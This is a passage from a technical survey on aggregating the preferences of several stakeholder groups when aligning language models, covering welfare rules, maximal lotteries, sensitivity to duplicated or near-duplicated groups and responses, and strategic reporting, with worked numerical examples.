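| Probabilities of a, b, c | 38.3, 43.3, 18.3 | 2.2, 97.8, 0 |
| Expected value to group 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Expected value to group 2 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
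| Expected value to group 3 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Group 3 has lost nearly everything, although nobody's opinion or weight has changed. When it was a separate group, leaving its utility near zero would have pulled down the Nash product. Inside the merged group, group 2's gains make up for group 3's losses.

A developer can prevent this by using the weighted geometric mean of the members' gains as the merged group's gain. For groups 2 and 3 this is x_2^(35/60) × x_3^(25/60), and raising it to the power 0.6 gives x_2^0.35 × x_3^0.25, the same as if the groups were separate. But the developer then has to know each member's gain, so merging groups no longer saves any work.

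### Multi-party RLHF

Zhong and colleagues (first circulated March 2024) provide the most developed theory of welfare rules for RLHF with several parties. They define a party as a persistent source of preferences that the developer observes across prompts. This definition does not determine how finely to divide people, so the same group of nurses could count as one party, two or two hundred.

The welfare rules belong to one family. For parties with positive values v_1 to v_M, welfare is

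W_α = ((v_1^α + … + v_M^α) / M)^(1/α).

The power mean of the parties' values with exponent α is their average at α = 1, which is the utilitarian objective. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As α falls towards minus infinity it becomes the value to the worst-off party, which is the egalitarian objective. Within this family, only Nash welfare ranks options the same way after we rescale one party's values, and only the utilitarian objective does so after we add a constant to them.

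The constant causes trouble for the Nash version. Pairwise comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so a developer can add any constant to every reward without changing the fit. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed one that is large enough to keep all values positive. They note that different constants can lead to different optimal policies and that their guarantees depend on the one chosen. The constant also controls how much a copy is worth. In the two-group case, let the values be C + p and C + 1 − p. With one entry each, p is 50 per cent whatever C is. If A enters twice, the results are:

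| Added constant C | Probability of a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

For the non-random policies that Zhong and colleagues consider here, p would be the share of prompts on which the policy's response is the one A prefers. Adding a large constant to the rewards makes everyone appear well off, so the geometric mean behaves almost like an ordinary average. Their appendix mentions the bargaining version, which removes the dependence on the constant by subtracting each party's fallback value. To use it, the developer would need some evidence about the fallback, in the same units as the rewards.

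The guarantees bound how far the learned policy's welfare falls short of the best achievable. For all three objectives, the gap is with high probability at most proportional to

C* × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features that describe a response, r the smaller number of dimensions along which the parties' rewards vary, and δ the accepted chance of failure. C* measures how well the data cover what the best policy would do. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in known features, that the developer knows which party made each comparison, and that parties answer honestly.

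Splitting and copying both weaken these guarantees. When parties supply different amounts of data, n is the smallest amount, so splitting a party in half without collecting more comparisons can halve n and raise the bound by up to about 40 per cent. Copying strains the diversity assumption that the parties' preferences together cover all r dimensions reasonably evenly. For two parties with completely unrelated preferences, the ratio of coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered dimensions is 1, but it rises to k when there are k copies of one party. Zhong and colleagues also prove that the Nash policy is nearly efficient, meaning that no party could gain more than a small fraction without a loss to another, but the bound on this fraction grows in proportion to the number of parties.

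More data brings the policy closer to the optimum for the given list of parties but doesn't correct the list. The experiments don't test how the list affects the result either. In the main simulation, 24 parties form three clusters of eight with similar preferences, half of the parties supply twice as many comparisons as the rest, and the method chooses among 729 policies. The method comes closer to the best Nash welfare than a single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons, even after Zhong and colleagues reweight those comparisons so that every party counts equally. This is good evidence for keeping the parties' rewards separate. But because the clusters are the same size, the simulation doesn't test what happens when one constituency has more parties than another.

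A smaller simulation has two parties and three responses, with one party supplying twice as much data. It uses a von Neumann winner (another name for a maximal lottery) instead of a welfare objective. Pooling all comparisons leaves an error that does not vanish as the data grow, but that error is measured against a benchmark that gives the two parties equal weight. If the party with the larger dataset also had twice as many people, a supporter of head-count weighting would consider the pooled answer correct.

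### Utilitarian, egalitarian and leximin rules

Under equal weights, the utilitarian rule is the most sensitive of the three to copies. In the two-group case it maximises kp + (1 − p), which produces a tie when each group has one entry. A second entry for A makes the rule choose a with certainty, as in NLHF. Under head-count weights, the utilitarian rule is the least sensitive to grouping, because the weighted group averages add up to the average over all people. Regrouping leaves the NLHF payoff table unchanged for the same reason.

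The drawback is that the rule has to compare different people's units of value. Doubling a group's reported values has the same effect as entering it twice, so controlling which groups are listed does not stop a group from gaining extra weight. The Nash product is immune to this kind of exaggeration. Normalising everyone's values to a common scale would help, but Treutlein argues against choosing a compromise that way, because it can leave some parties worse off than no compromise would.

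Copying a party can make NLHF and the utilitarian rule disagree. Zhong and colleagues show that with one or two equally weighted parties whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the von Neumann winner, which NLHF selects, is also the utilitarian choice. Suppose one party has a reward gap of +1 between responses x and y and the other has a gap of −3. Both methods choose y. If the first party enters twice, the gaps add up to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the utilitarian rule still chooses y. But the average probability of preferring x rises to (0.731 + 0.731 + 0.047)/3, or 50.3 per cent, so x becomes the von Neumann winner.

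The egalitarian rule maximises the gain of the worst-off group. Registering exact copies of a group doesn't change the outcome, because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the smallest one. The rule needs no weights or head count.

The maximin rule, which chooses the policy with the highest gain for the worst-off group, does react to finer splits. Suppose a policy gives nine of ten doctors a gain of 1 and the tenth, who has a different specialty, nothing. The doctors' average gain is 0.9. A second group gains 0.6 from this policy, and an alternative policy gives everybody 0.5. With two groups, the rule compares 0.6 with 0.5 and chooses the first policy. If the tenth doctor's specialty counts as a separate group, the rule compares 0 with 0.5 and chooses the alternative. Methods that train for the worst-off of K clusters, such as *MaxMin-RLHF*, depend on K for the same reason.

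The family of welfare rules from multi-party RLHF makes it possible to see both kinds of sensitivity together. In the two-group case with k copies of A, the best policy satisfies

p / (1 − p) = k^(1/(1 − α)) for α below 1.

The next table gives the result for two copies. The last column shows what the ten-person group is worth if its members enter one by one with head-count weights. The group is worth 0.90 if they enter as one group.

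| α | Probability of a when A enters twice | Worth of the ten-person group, members entered singly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.81 |
| 0 (Nash) | 66.7% | 0 |
| −1 | 58.6% | 0 |
| Minus infinity (egalitarian) | 50% | 0 |

As α falls, copying a group matters less, and splitting a group whose members fare differently matters more. Fixing total weights removes the effect of exact copies for every α, but how we group people who disagree still affects the outcome under every rule except the utilitarian one. So if a developer wants extra protection for badly off groups, the outcome will depend on how groups are defined.

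Leximin is a common refinement of the egalitarian rule. If two policies are equally good for the worst-off group, it compares the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. This seems a harmless way to break ties, but it makes the rule sensitive to copies. Suppose policy P gives groups A, B and C gains of 1, 2 and 5, and policy Q gives them 2, 1 and 4. In ascending order these are 1, 2, 5 and 1, 2, 4, so leximin chooses P. If A enters twice, the lists become 1, 1, 2, 5 for P and 1, 2, 2, 4 for Q. Q is now better at the second position, and leximin chooses Q. With every entry counting equally, the four rules compare as follows:

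| Rule | One entry each | A entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total) | P, by 8 to 7 | Tie, 9 to 9 |
| Nash product, fallback of 0 | P, by 10 to 8 | Q, by 16 to 10 |
| Egalitarian | Tie, 1 to 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| Leximin | P | Q |

Applying leximin to individuals instead of groups solves the relabelling problem. If each group has two members, P gives individual gains of 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5 and Q gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, so P ranks higher under any grouping. But the developer needs an estimate of every person's gain, and the gain of one badly served person can determine the choice between policies that affect millions.

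## What changes when each group acts strategically?

The methods covered so far take the preferences that groups supply as given. If groups can choose what to report, or how hard to try to influence the system, entering a group twice can change how every group behaves as well as the weights.

### Reporting to an average

In a simple example, a developer has to set one number between 0 and 1, such as how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions. Two groups each report a number, and the system adopts the average. One group wants 0.2 and the other 0.8, and each prefers outcomes closer to its target.

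Honest reports of 0.2 and 0.8 would average 0.5. But the first group can lower the average by reporting less than 0.2, and the second can raise it by reporting more than 0.8. In equilibrium they report 0 and 1, and the outcome is still 0.5 because the two exaggerations cancel out.

They stop cancelling out when the second group enters more than once and every entry counts equally:

| Entries for the second group | Outcome with honest reports | Outcome in equilibrium |
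|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With three extra copies, the second group gets exactly the outcome it wants, 0.8. With honest reports, no number of copies would be enough, because the first group's 0.2 would always keep the average below 0.8. Entries beyond the fourth don't change the outcome. If all five entries reported 1, the outcome would be 0.83, so they lower their reports to an average of 0.96 to keep it at 0.8.

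If the copies must instead share the group's original weight of one half, they all report 1 and the outcome stays at 0.5, however many copies there are.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, solve this game for any number of voters and any weights. A voter who wants more than the current outcome reports the maximum, and one who wants less reports the minimum. Only a voter whose target equals the outcome may report something in between. The equilibrium outcome y is therefore the one number that satisfies

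weight of voters who want more than y ≤ y ≤ weight of voters who want at least y.

Only the total weight on each side of y matters, so splitting a group into like-minded parts has no effect if the total stays fixed. Moving weight between groups on the same side has no effect either. The parts also would not gain by coordinating. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, cite a proof by Bilodeau that no coalition of voters can benefit all its members by jointly changing their reports.

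The condition also implies that an extra copy never hurts its group here, unlike under maximal lotteries. If the outcome is below the copy's target, the copy raises the share of entries with targets above the outcome, so the outcome rises or stays the same. It cannot rise past the copy's target, because the copy puts downward pressure on any outcome above it.

Merging groups with different targets can change the outcome, even under head-count weights. Take three groups of equal size that want 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In equilibrium they report 0, 0 and 1, so the outcome is 0.33. Now merge the second and third groups into a bloc that aims for the average of their targets, 0.6. The bloc has two thirds of the weight and reports 0.9, while the first group still reports 0, so the outcome is 0.6. The members who wanted 0.3 are worse off, because their weight now pushes the outcome up instead of down.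 With honest reports, the average would have been 0.43 both before and after the merger. Exact averages and head-count weights are enough to make grouping irrelevant when people report honestly, but not when they report strategically.

### The connection with generalised medians

Renault and Trannoy show that when n voters have equal weights, the equilibrium outcome is also the median of their n targets and the n − 1 fixed numbers 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. When the second group has two entries, the list is 0.2, 0.33, 0.67, 0.8, 0.8, and the median is 0.67.

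Moulin (1980) studied such medians as voting rules. He considered n voters who each have a favourite point and like outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. He looked at rules that use only the favourite points, treat all voters alike and never choose an outcome when every voter prefers another. Among these, the rules that never reward misreporting are exactly the medians of the n favourite points and n − 1 fixed numbers.

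A developer could therefore ask for targets, compute the median directly and get the same outcome as the averaging game without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. Groups would still have a reason to enter twice, because each new entry changes both the list of targets and the fixed numbers added to it, which depend on the number of voters. The outcomes would be the same as those in the right-hand column of the table. The ordinary median, with no added numbers, is even more sensitive to extra entries and moves to 0.8 as soon as the second group has two.

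Merging electorates causes fewer problems. If two electorates would each settle on the same y, the combined electorate would too, because the equilibrium condition holds for any weighted average of their shares. This is the idea behind population-consistency, also called reinforcement, in social choice theory. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) uses reinforcement to characterise an extension of Moulin's rules to voters who report a range instead of a point. One of its rules replaces each range with two ballots, one at each end, and takes the median. Counting every voter twice is harmless because nobody gains weight relative to anyone else.

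Renault and Trannoy cite Marchese and Montefiori (2010) as the first laboratory experiment on how far participants exaggerate. It did not find strong misreporting, and the outcomes fell between the honest average and the equilibrium. If that pattern held in the example above, giving the second group four entries would produce an outcome between 0.68 and 0.80.

Evidence from taxation suggests more extreme behaviour. French firms pay a training tax and choose which schools or programmes receive it, so the final allocation is a weighted average of their choices. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically fund a single institution, though they may do so for convenience rather than strategy. The tax depends on a firm's wage bill, so a firm that split into two subsidiaries would also divide its weight between them.

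### When merging hurts the players who merge

In the averaging game, splitting a group affects the outcome only by changing the weights. Economists have studied other games in which the number of decision-makers matters by itself. The best-known case is a merger in the Cournot model, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) pointed out in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that some mergers in this model reduce the merging firms' joint profits.

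A standard example has three identical firms with no costs, selling at a price of 1 minus total output. Each produces 1/4 and earns 1/16, so any two together earn 1/8. If two merge, the market has two equal firms and each earns 1/9, so the merged firm earns less than the pair did before.

| | Pair's output | Pair's profit | Outsider's output | Outsider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
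| Merged, if the outsider did not react | 3/8 | 9/64 | 1/4 | 3/32 |
| Merged, in equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The merged firm cuts output because it now takes into account that each half's sales lower the price for the other half. This would raise the pair's profit if the outsider kept its output fixed, but the outsider responds to the higher price by producing more, and the pair earns less than before.

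Only very large mergers avoid the loss in this example. When m of n firms merge, they gain only if (n + 1)² is greater than m(n − m + 2)². With five firms, four would just break even by merging. With ten, at least nine would have to merge to gain. The result also depends on how firms compete. If firms with differentiated products set prices instead of quantities, outsiders usually respond to a merger by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firm.

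The mechanism that can make firms lose by merging doesn't carry over to stakeholder groups that share an AI policy. Two firms with identical interests still take customers from each other, but two copies of a stakeholder group want the same policy, so they have nothing to compete over. Groups also have assigned weights, which firms don't. Two like-minded groups that merge under equal-group weighting do lose influence, but only because they then count as one group instead of two, as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

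The outsider's reaction carries over, and separate decision-makers still ignore their effects on each other. When groups share a policy, though, this can leave a group worse off if it splits. In a simple example, two opposed groups, A and B, influence a system by supplying comparisons. The probability of A's favourite response is A's share of all comparisons, as it would be under the Nash product with exponents set by those shares. Each group values getting its favourite response for certain at 1, and supplying comparisons has a cost in the same units. A then splits into two halves, each with half the members and half the stake, that decide separately how much to contribute.

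| | A as one player | A as two players |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by A, in total | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Effort by B | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Probability of A's favourite | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Net value to A, in total | 1/4 | 2/9 |
| Net value to B | 1/4 | 4/9 |

Each half of A must supply all of its own effort but receives only half of the resulting benefit, so both contribute too little. This is a constructed case, and the result would weaken if the halves could agree on a joint contribution. Still, the case suggests that a developer who lets the volume of feedback set the weights may favour constituencies with one well-organised representative over equally large ones with several.

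### AI agents that choose whom to represent

Rivalry between firms more closely resembles competition between several AI systems for the same audience. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models this competition as a game whose players are language-model agents that run social media accounts. Each agent chooses which human subpopulations to imitate, so the subpopulations are options in the game rather than players.

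Wang and colleagues fine-tune one model on data from each of D subpopulations. Each of M agents then picks a vector of weights w, which add up to one, and answers with the corresponding mixture of the D models. An agent's payoff has three parts, whose importance depends on positive coefficients β_A, β_I and β_D:

- Attention: β_A × the sum of a_i w_i, where a_i is subpopulation i's share of the people.
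- Inconsistency: minus β_I × the sum, over all pairs of subpopulations i and j, of c_ij (w_i + w_j)², where c_ij measures how much their models' answers differ.
- Overlap: minus β_D × the sum, over all other agents, of the products of the two agents' weights on each subpopulation.

If C is the matrix that collects the inconsistency terms, the equilibrium is

w = (2β_I C + (M − 1)β_D × identity matrix)^(−1) × (β_A a − λ),

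where the same number λ is subtracted from every entry and makes the weights add up to one. All agents choose the same mixture. The formula requires at least two agents and a positive weight for every subpopulation. It can also break down at a finite number of values of β_D/β_I. If the formula gives any weight of zero or less, no equilibrium exists in which every agent gives weight to every subpopulation.

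Wang and colleagues' main finding is that the agents can nearly ignore a subpopulation, which they call political exclusion. They applied the formula to a grid of coefficients and counted a weight below 5 per cent as exclusion. With data on five personality traits, exclusion covered 4.5 per cent of the grid for a reasoning version of the model Qwen3-4B and 0.5 per cent for the ordinary version. Even the most common trait could be excluded if its model's answers differed enough from the others. These equilibria were calculated, so they don't show that language models left to compete would behave this way.

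A zero weight also doesn't necessarily mean that a subpopulation is excluded. With two agents and two equally large subpopulations, there is another equilibrium in which each agent serves a different subpopulation and gives the other zero weight, so both are covered. Wang and colleagues still count any equilibrium with a zero weight as exclusion.

The paper varies the coefficients but keeps the list of subpopulations and the number of agents fixed. The effects of duplication below come from applying its formula to a constructed case in which β_A = β_D = 1 and two subpopulations make up 60 and 40 per cent of the people.

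Adding agents moves the mixture towards equal weights. With two agents, each agent gives the two subpopulations weights of 60 and 40 per cent. With three agents the weights are 55 and 45 per cent, and with eleven they are 51 and 49. Each new agent makes the popular choice more crowded, so population shares matter less. The inconsistency penalty has no effect here, because with only two subpopulations w_1 + w_2 is always one, which makes the penalty constant.

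Splitting a subpopulation has a larger effect. Keep three agents, let the two subpopulations' answers differ by c = 0.5, and list the smaller one as two identical halves with 20 per cent of the people each. Under head-count weighting this should change nothing, but the weights become:

| β_I | Larger subpopulation | Smaller one, both halves together |
|---|---|---|
| Any value, before the split | 55% | 45% |
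| Close to 0, after the split | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| 0.2, after the split | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| 0.8, after the split | 29.4% | 70.6% |
| 2, after the split | 10% | 90% |

When β_I reaches 2.8, the larger subpopulation's weight falls to zero.

Two parts of the payoff cause this. The overlap term compares weights instead of answers, so it treats two agents that imitate different halves of the same subpopulation as completely different, even though they produce identical text. The inconsistency term counts the larger subpopulation's disagreement twice, once with each half. The halves are therefore not clones under the axiom of consequentialism, which requires cloned actions to give everybody the same payoffs. Measuring overlap between the agents' answers would remove the first problem, and weighting each disagreement by the sizes of the subpopulations should reduce the second.

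The experiments by Wang and colleagues would be more sensitive to splitting than their theory. In the theory, a_i is a population share, so the two halves of a split subpopulation divide it between them. In the experiments, a_i measures how closely a subpopulation's model matches human survey answers, so two identical models would each get the full value. With attention values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 and β_I close to 0, the smaller subpopulation's combined weight rises from 45 to 60 per cent. If the two halves divided the 0.4 between them, it would rise to 53.3 per cent.

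This also complicates Wang and colleagues' proposal to raise β_D, the reward for being different, which they find greatly reduces exclusion. A high β_D pushes the agents towards equal weight for every entry on the list, which makes being listed twice more valuable.

### When the players are policies

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the NLHF game from two policies to n. Each policy is trained to produce responses that people prefer to those of the other n − 1, subject to the usual KL penalty. In the main version, a single preference model compares all the policies' responses, so the players don't represent different stakeholder groups. A policy's opponents are earlier checkpoints of itself, each with an adjustable weight.

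In this version, copying an opponent means counting an old checkpoint twice. This doesn't change whose preferences the payoff contains, and the developer could undo it by halving the checkpoint's weight. Copying a stakeholder group would change the preference model but not the number of policies.

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a model with nine billion parameters, for three rounds. Another model supplied the preferences in place of human annotators, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate depended on the number of players as follows:

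| Players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 53.32% | 54.34% | 57.27% | 57.42% |

The three-player version also beat INPO, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, by 57.27 to 56.09 per cent on this benchmark and by 52.26 to 48.03 per cent on another, Arena-Hard. Adding a fourth player gained 0.15 points, which is small given that repeated runs of the method varied by about 0.09. These numbers measure how well additional opponents help training, not fairness between groups.

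Whether the number of policies changes the equilibrium itself depends on how the game scores a response against several others. The update rule that Wu and colleagues analyse averages pairwise comparisons. If all the opponents follow the same policy, this average equals a single comparison, so the equilibrium in which everybody plays the same policy doesn't change, however many policies there are.

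They also define the game more generally, using the chance that people prefer a response to all the others at once. In this version the number of policies can matter, as a small derivation shows. Suppose there is no KL penalty, 60 per cent of people prefer x to y, each person picks the best response on offer, and people choose at random between identical responses. With two policies, both always answer x. With three, a policy facing two x's would get a third of the choices by answering x but 40 per cent by answering y, so the policies no longer all answer x every time. In the equilibrium where all the policies are the same, each answers x with probability 80 per cent. With four policies the probability is 68 per cent, and it approaches 60 per cent as more are added. A developer could therefore move from majority rule towards proportionality by adding policies, without adding or removing any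 stakeholders.

A second version comes closer to representing groups because each policy has its own reward model, which could stand for a constituency. Wu and colleagues used three general-purpose reward models, and going from two players to three raised the resulting policies' win rates by 1.8 to 3.9 points. But each added player had a different reward model, not a copy of an existing one. They also acknowledge that this version isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

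Even here, a second player with the same reward model would not give its group a second vote, because training still optimizes each policy for its own reward model. The copy would influence the other policies indirectly. Training builds each policy from a weighted blend of its opponents and then adjusts it towards its own rewards, so the copy would shift that blend unless it and the original shared one weight. Training also produces n policies instead of one, so if a developer deploys only one, which one it chooses could matter more to the groups than the number of players.

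## Do near-duplicates behave like exact clones?

Exact clones are rare. Two paraphrases of an answer usually differ in some detail that a few people care about, and two similar groups of nurses disagree about something. Under maximal lotteries, a near-copy of a response has almost the same effect as an exact copy when the contests with other responses are clear. But when one of those contests is close to a tie, a near-copy can change the outcome drastically, however slightly it differs from the original.

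### A small difference that changes the lottery

Halpern and colleagues state that approximate clones can affect a maximal lottery "even if the approximation is arbitrarily precise". They give no example, but three responses are enough to construct one. Suppose 200 people rank a response y, a reworded version y′ and an unrelated response z:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 45 | y, y′, z |
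| 54 | y′, y, z |
| 45 | z, y, y′ |
| 54 | z, y′, y |
| 2 | y, z, y′ |

If only y and z are available, y wins by 101 votes to 99, and the maximal lottery gives it all the probability despite a margin of just 0.01. Adding y′, a reworded version of y, creates a cycle. y′ beats y by 108 to 92, a margin of 0.08, and loses to z by 99 to 101, a margin of 0.01. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so y gets 10 per cent, z gets 80 per cent and y′ gets 10 per cent. Adding y′ therefore raises z from zero to 80 per cent, although only two of the 200 people rank z between y and y′.

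Making the versions even more alike doesn't change z's share. In a population of 2,000 with 495, 504, 495, 504 and 2 people in the five rows, only one person in a thousand separates y from y′. All three margins are a tenth of their former size, but their ratios are the same, so z still gets 80 per cent.

The probabilities change a lot, but the change makes little difference in a vote. If both versions of y count as y, the new policy answers y 20 per cent of the time and z 80 per cent. In the population of 200, people would prefer y to the new policy's answer only 50.4 per cent of the time.

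### Why the example needs a near-tie

z gains only because y beats it and y′ loses to it. If y leads z by a margin m, the rewording has to do worse than y against z by more than m. With a lead of 0.20, for instance, a rewording that costs y less than 0.20 against z still beats z, so z stays at zero. For any fixed lead, a close enough copy is therefore harmless.

A cycle with large margins is also stable. In the running example, groups of 40, 35 and 25 people give a, b and c probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 per cent. Add a rewording b′ that 52 of the 100 people prefer to b. Everyone ranks b and b′ next to each other except one member of group 3, who ranks b′, c, a, b. Then b′ loses to a by 0.28, compared with 0.30 for b, and beats c by 0.52, compared with 0.50 for b. The new probabilities are 52 per cent for a, 20 for b′ and 28 for c. The probabilities of a and c have moved by two points each,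 although b has lost its entire share to b′.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) defines an ε-maximal lottery as a policy whose response people prefer to that of any other policy at least ½ − ε of the time. Suppose y′ is added to a list containing y, and replacing y by y′ changes no preference probability by more than ε. Moving the probability of y′ onto y then turns any maximal lottery for the longer list into an ε-maximal lottery for the original list, because the move lowers the probability that people prefer its response to any opponent's by at most ε. If the original list has only one maximal lottery, the ε-maximal lotteries converge to it as ε shrinks to zero, so the probabilities of all responses other than y and y′ must converge to their original values.

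How quickly near-duplicates come to behave like exact clones depends on how close the original contests were. When y beats z by only 101 to 99, always answering z is already 0.005-maximal, so a small disturbance can lead to almost any policy being selected.

### Near-clones in elections

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, studies the same problem for voting rules that name winners. The paper measures closeness in two ways:

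- The deletion measure, α, is the share of voters who do not rank the two candidates side by side.
- The swap measure, β, is the average number of other candidates that voters place between the two.

α and β are both zero for exact clones, and both are 0.01 for y and y′ in the population of 200. But they can differ widely. If nine of ten voters rank two candidates side by side and the tenth puts 98 others between them, α is 0.1 and β is 9.8.

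Delemazure first considers a strict requirement. Deleting either near-clone must leave the result for the other candidates unchanged, and if one of the pair won before, the survivor must win afterwards. No rule that follows the majority between two candidates can meet this requirement for any α or β above zero. The proof needs 2k + 1 voters, of whom k rank a, b, c, another k rank c, b, a, and one ranks a, c, b. Here b and c are exact clones, and a single voter separates a from b. Every possible winner leads to a contradiction:

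- If a wins, b should win after a leaves, but c beats b by one vote.
- If b wins, c should win after b leaves, but a beats c by one vote.
- If c wins, b should win after c leaves, but a beats b by one vote.

The same voters are a problem for maximal lotteries. When only b and c are available, the lottery puts all its probability on c. Adding a moves all the probability to a, even though a is nearly a clone of b, which had zero probability.

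A weaker requirement is that at least one of the two near-clones can leave without changing the result. Delemazure tests this on instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, all of which are independent of exact clones. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and Schulze's rule compares candidates by their strongest chains of majority wins. With four or more candidates, all three rules fail the requirement for every α or β above zero. In the counterexample for ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, a wins when its near-clone b also runs, but c wins if b leaves and d wins if a leaves.

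The results are better with three candidates, provided the rule elects a single winner. Instant runoff then meets the weaker requirement for α up to one third, and the other two rules meet it for any α. Any rule that always elects a majority winner also meets it whenever a majority winner exists, because at least one of the near-clones must lose, and removing that candidate doesn't change the winner.

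The positive result for three candidates does not extend to maximal lotteries. In the example with y, y′ and z, deleting y′ lowers z's probability from 80 per cent to zero, and deleting y raises it to 100 per cent. If y′ beat y by only 0.02, z would start at 50 per cent and either deletion would change its probability by 50 percentage points. Delemazure leaves randomised rules to future work and suggests a softer requirement for them, which would let a candidate's probability change by up to an amount that depends on α or β. The example shows that maximal lotteries cannot meet any such limit that shrinks to zero as the clones become more alike.

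These are worst cases, so Delemazure also looked at how often near-clones matter in three real datasets. The first contains 1,070 local elections in Scotland with 3 to 14 candidates, restricted to voters who ranked every candidate. None had exact clones. Across elections, the closest pair had an average α of 0.24 and β of 0.44. Among pairs with α of at most 0.2, 99.4 per cent came from the same party. When only pairs from different parties count, the averages for the closest pair rise to 0.45 and 0.9.

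The second dataset, the closest to language-model alignment, contains 2,581 deliberations in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise the group's views. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of them, compared with 17.3 per cent in simulations with random rankings. The third dataset covers 48 figure-skating competitions, each with seven to nine judges and 14 to 30 skaters. In 46 per cent of these, every judge placed the same two skaters next to each other, and the closest pairs had an average α of 0.09 and β of 0.135.

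The next table shows how often the rules met the strict requirement for pairs with 0 < α ≤ 0.2. Rates for the weaker requirement are in brackets.

| Rule | Deliberations | Scottish elections | Figure skating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 85% (96%) | 94% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Ranked pairs | 83% (96%) | 94% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Borda | 71% (93%) | 84% (92%) | 100% (100%) |
| Plurality | 73% (92%) | 84% (87%) | 100% (100%) |

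The caption of Delemazure's table labels these figures as violations, but they must be successes, because the rules proved independent of exact clones score 100 per cent on exact clones. So independence of exact clones helps with near-clones in practice. In the deliberations, however, even the better rules broke the strict requirement about one time in six when one person in five separated the two statements (α = 0.2). Every rule did well on skating, probably because it usually had a clear winner.

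The weaker requirement is less informative than its high scores suggest. Instant runoff violated it for 5 per cent of the deliberation pairs with an α of 0.4, but for only 3 per cent of the pairs that nobody ranked side by side. In such pairs one statement is often a clear loser, so deleting it does not change the result. Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries, so it is unknown how often near-clones affect them on real data.

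Near-clones can also appear when the candidates are AI systems. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested ranking algorithms that choose which agents to compare. In synthetic data, it added eight near-clones to the original eight agents, placing each directly above or below the agent it copied. Ranking errors generally rose, but ranking sixteen agents is harder than ranking eight even without clones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

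### Near-clones in reward learning

Delemazure's measures require people's rankings, but Procaccia and colleagues define closeness by the responses themselves. They represent each response as a point in a feature space, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. They assume that any person's rewards for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those responses.

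In their definition, a reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of responses and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of one already on the list changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the two responses rewards within δ of each other.

Halpern and colleagues state a stricter version in which one ε must work for every list. If the definition is applied to the probabilities of outside responses instead of rewards, maximal lotteries fail this version because y's lead over z can be arbitrarily small. A suitable ε still exists for each list with a unique maximal lottery, since a close enough copy is harmless there.

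Standard reward learning fails both versions, even when the copy is exact. Procaccia and colleagues' proof uses three types of people, making up 40, 30 and 30 per cent, who rank a, b, c; c, a, b; and b, c, a. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they sometimes pick the response they like less. The Borda scores, which determine the order of the learned rewards, are:

| Response | Original list | After adding an exact copy of c |
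|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| copy of c | – | 1.91 |

b overtakes a because it does well against c and now meets it twice. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but merging near-copies requires a cutoff for similarity, and responses just beyond the cutoff would still cause trouble.

Their solution gives each response a weight equal to the share of the feature space that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. They illustrate the weights with a square that has responses at three corners:

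| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from its neighbour. The pair's total weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.420, whereas weighting responses equally would raise it from a third to a half. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method meets their definition. Their proof sets ε proportional to δ², so halving the permitted change in rewards requires the copy to be four times closer. Because the constant of proportionality depends on the list, the proof does not establish the stricter version.

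In the example with the copy of c, if a, b and c had equal feature-space weights and c's weight were split between its two versions, the weighted win rates would be 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c. These are the same as before the copy was added, so a stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator:

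| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

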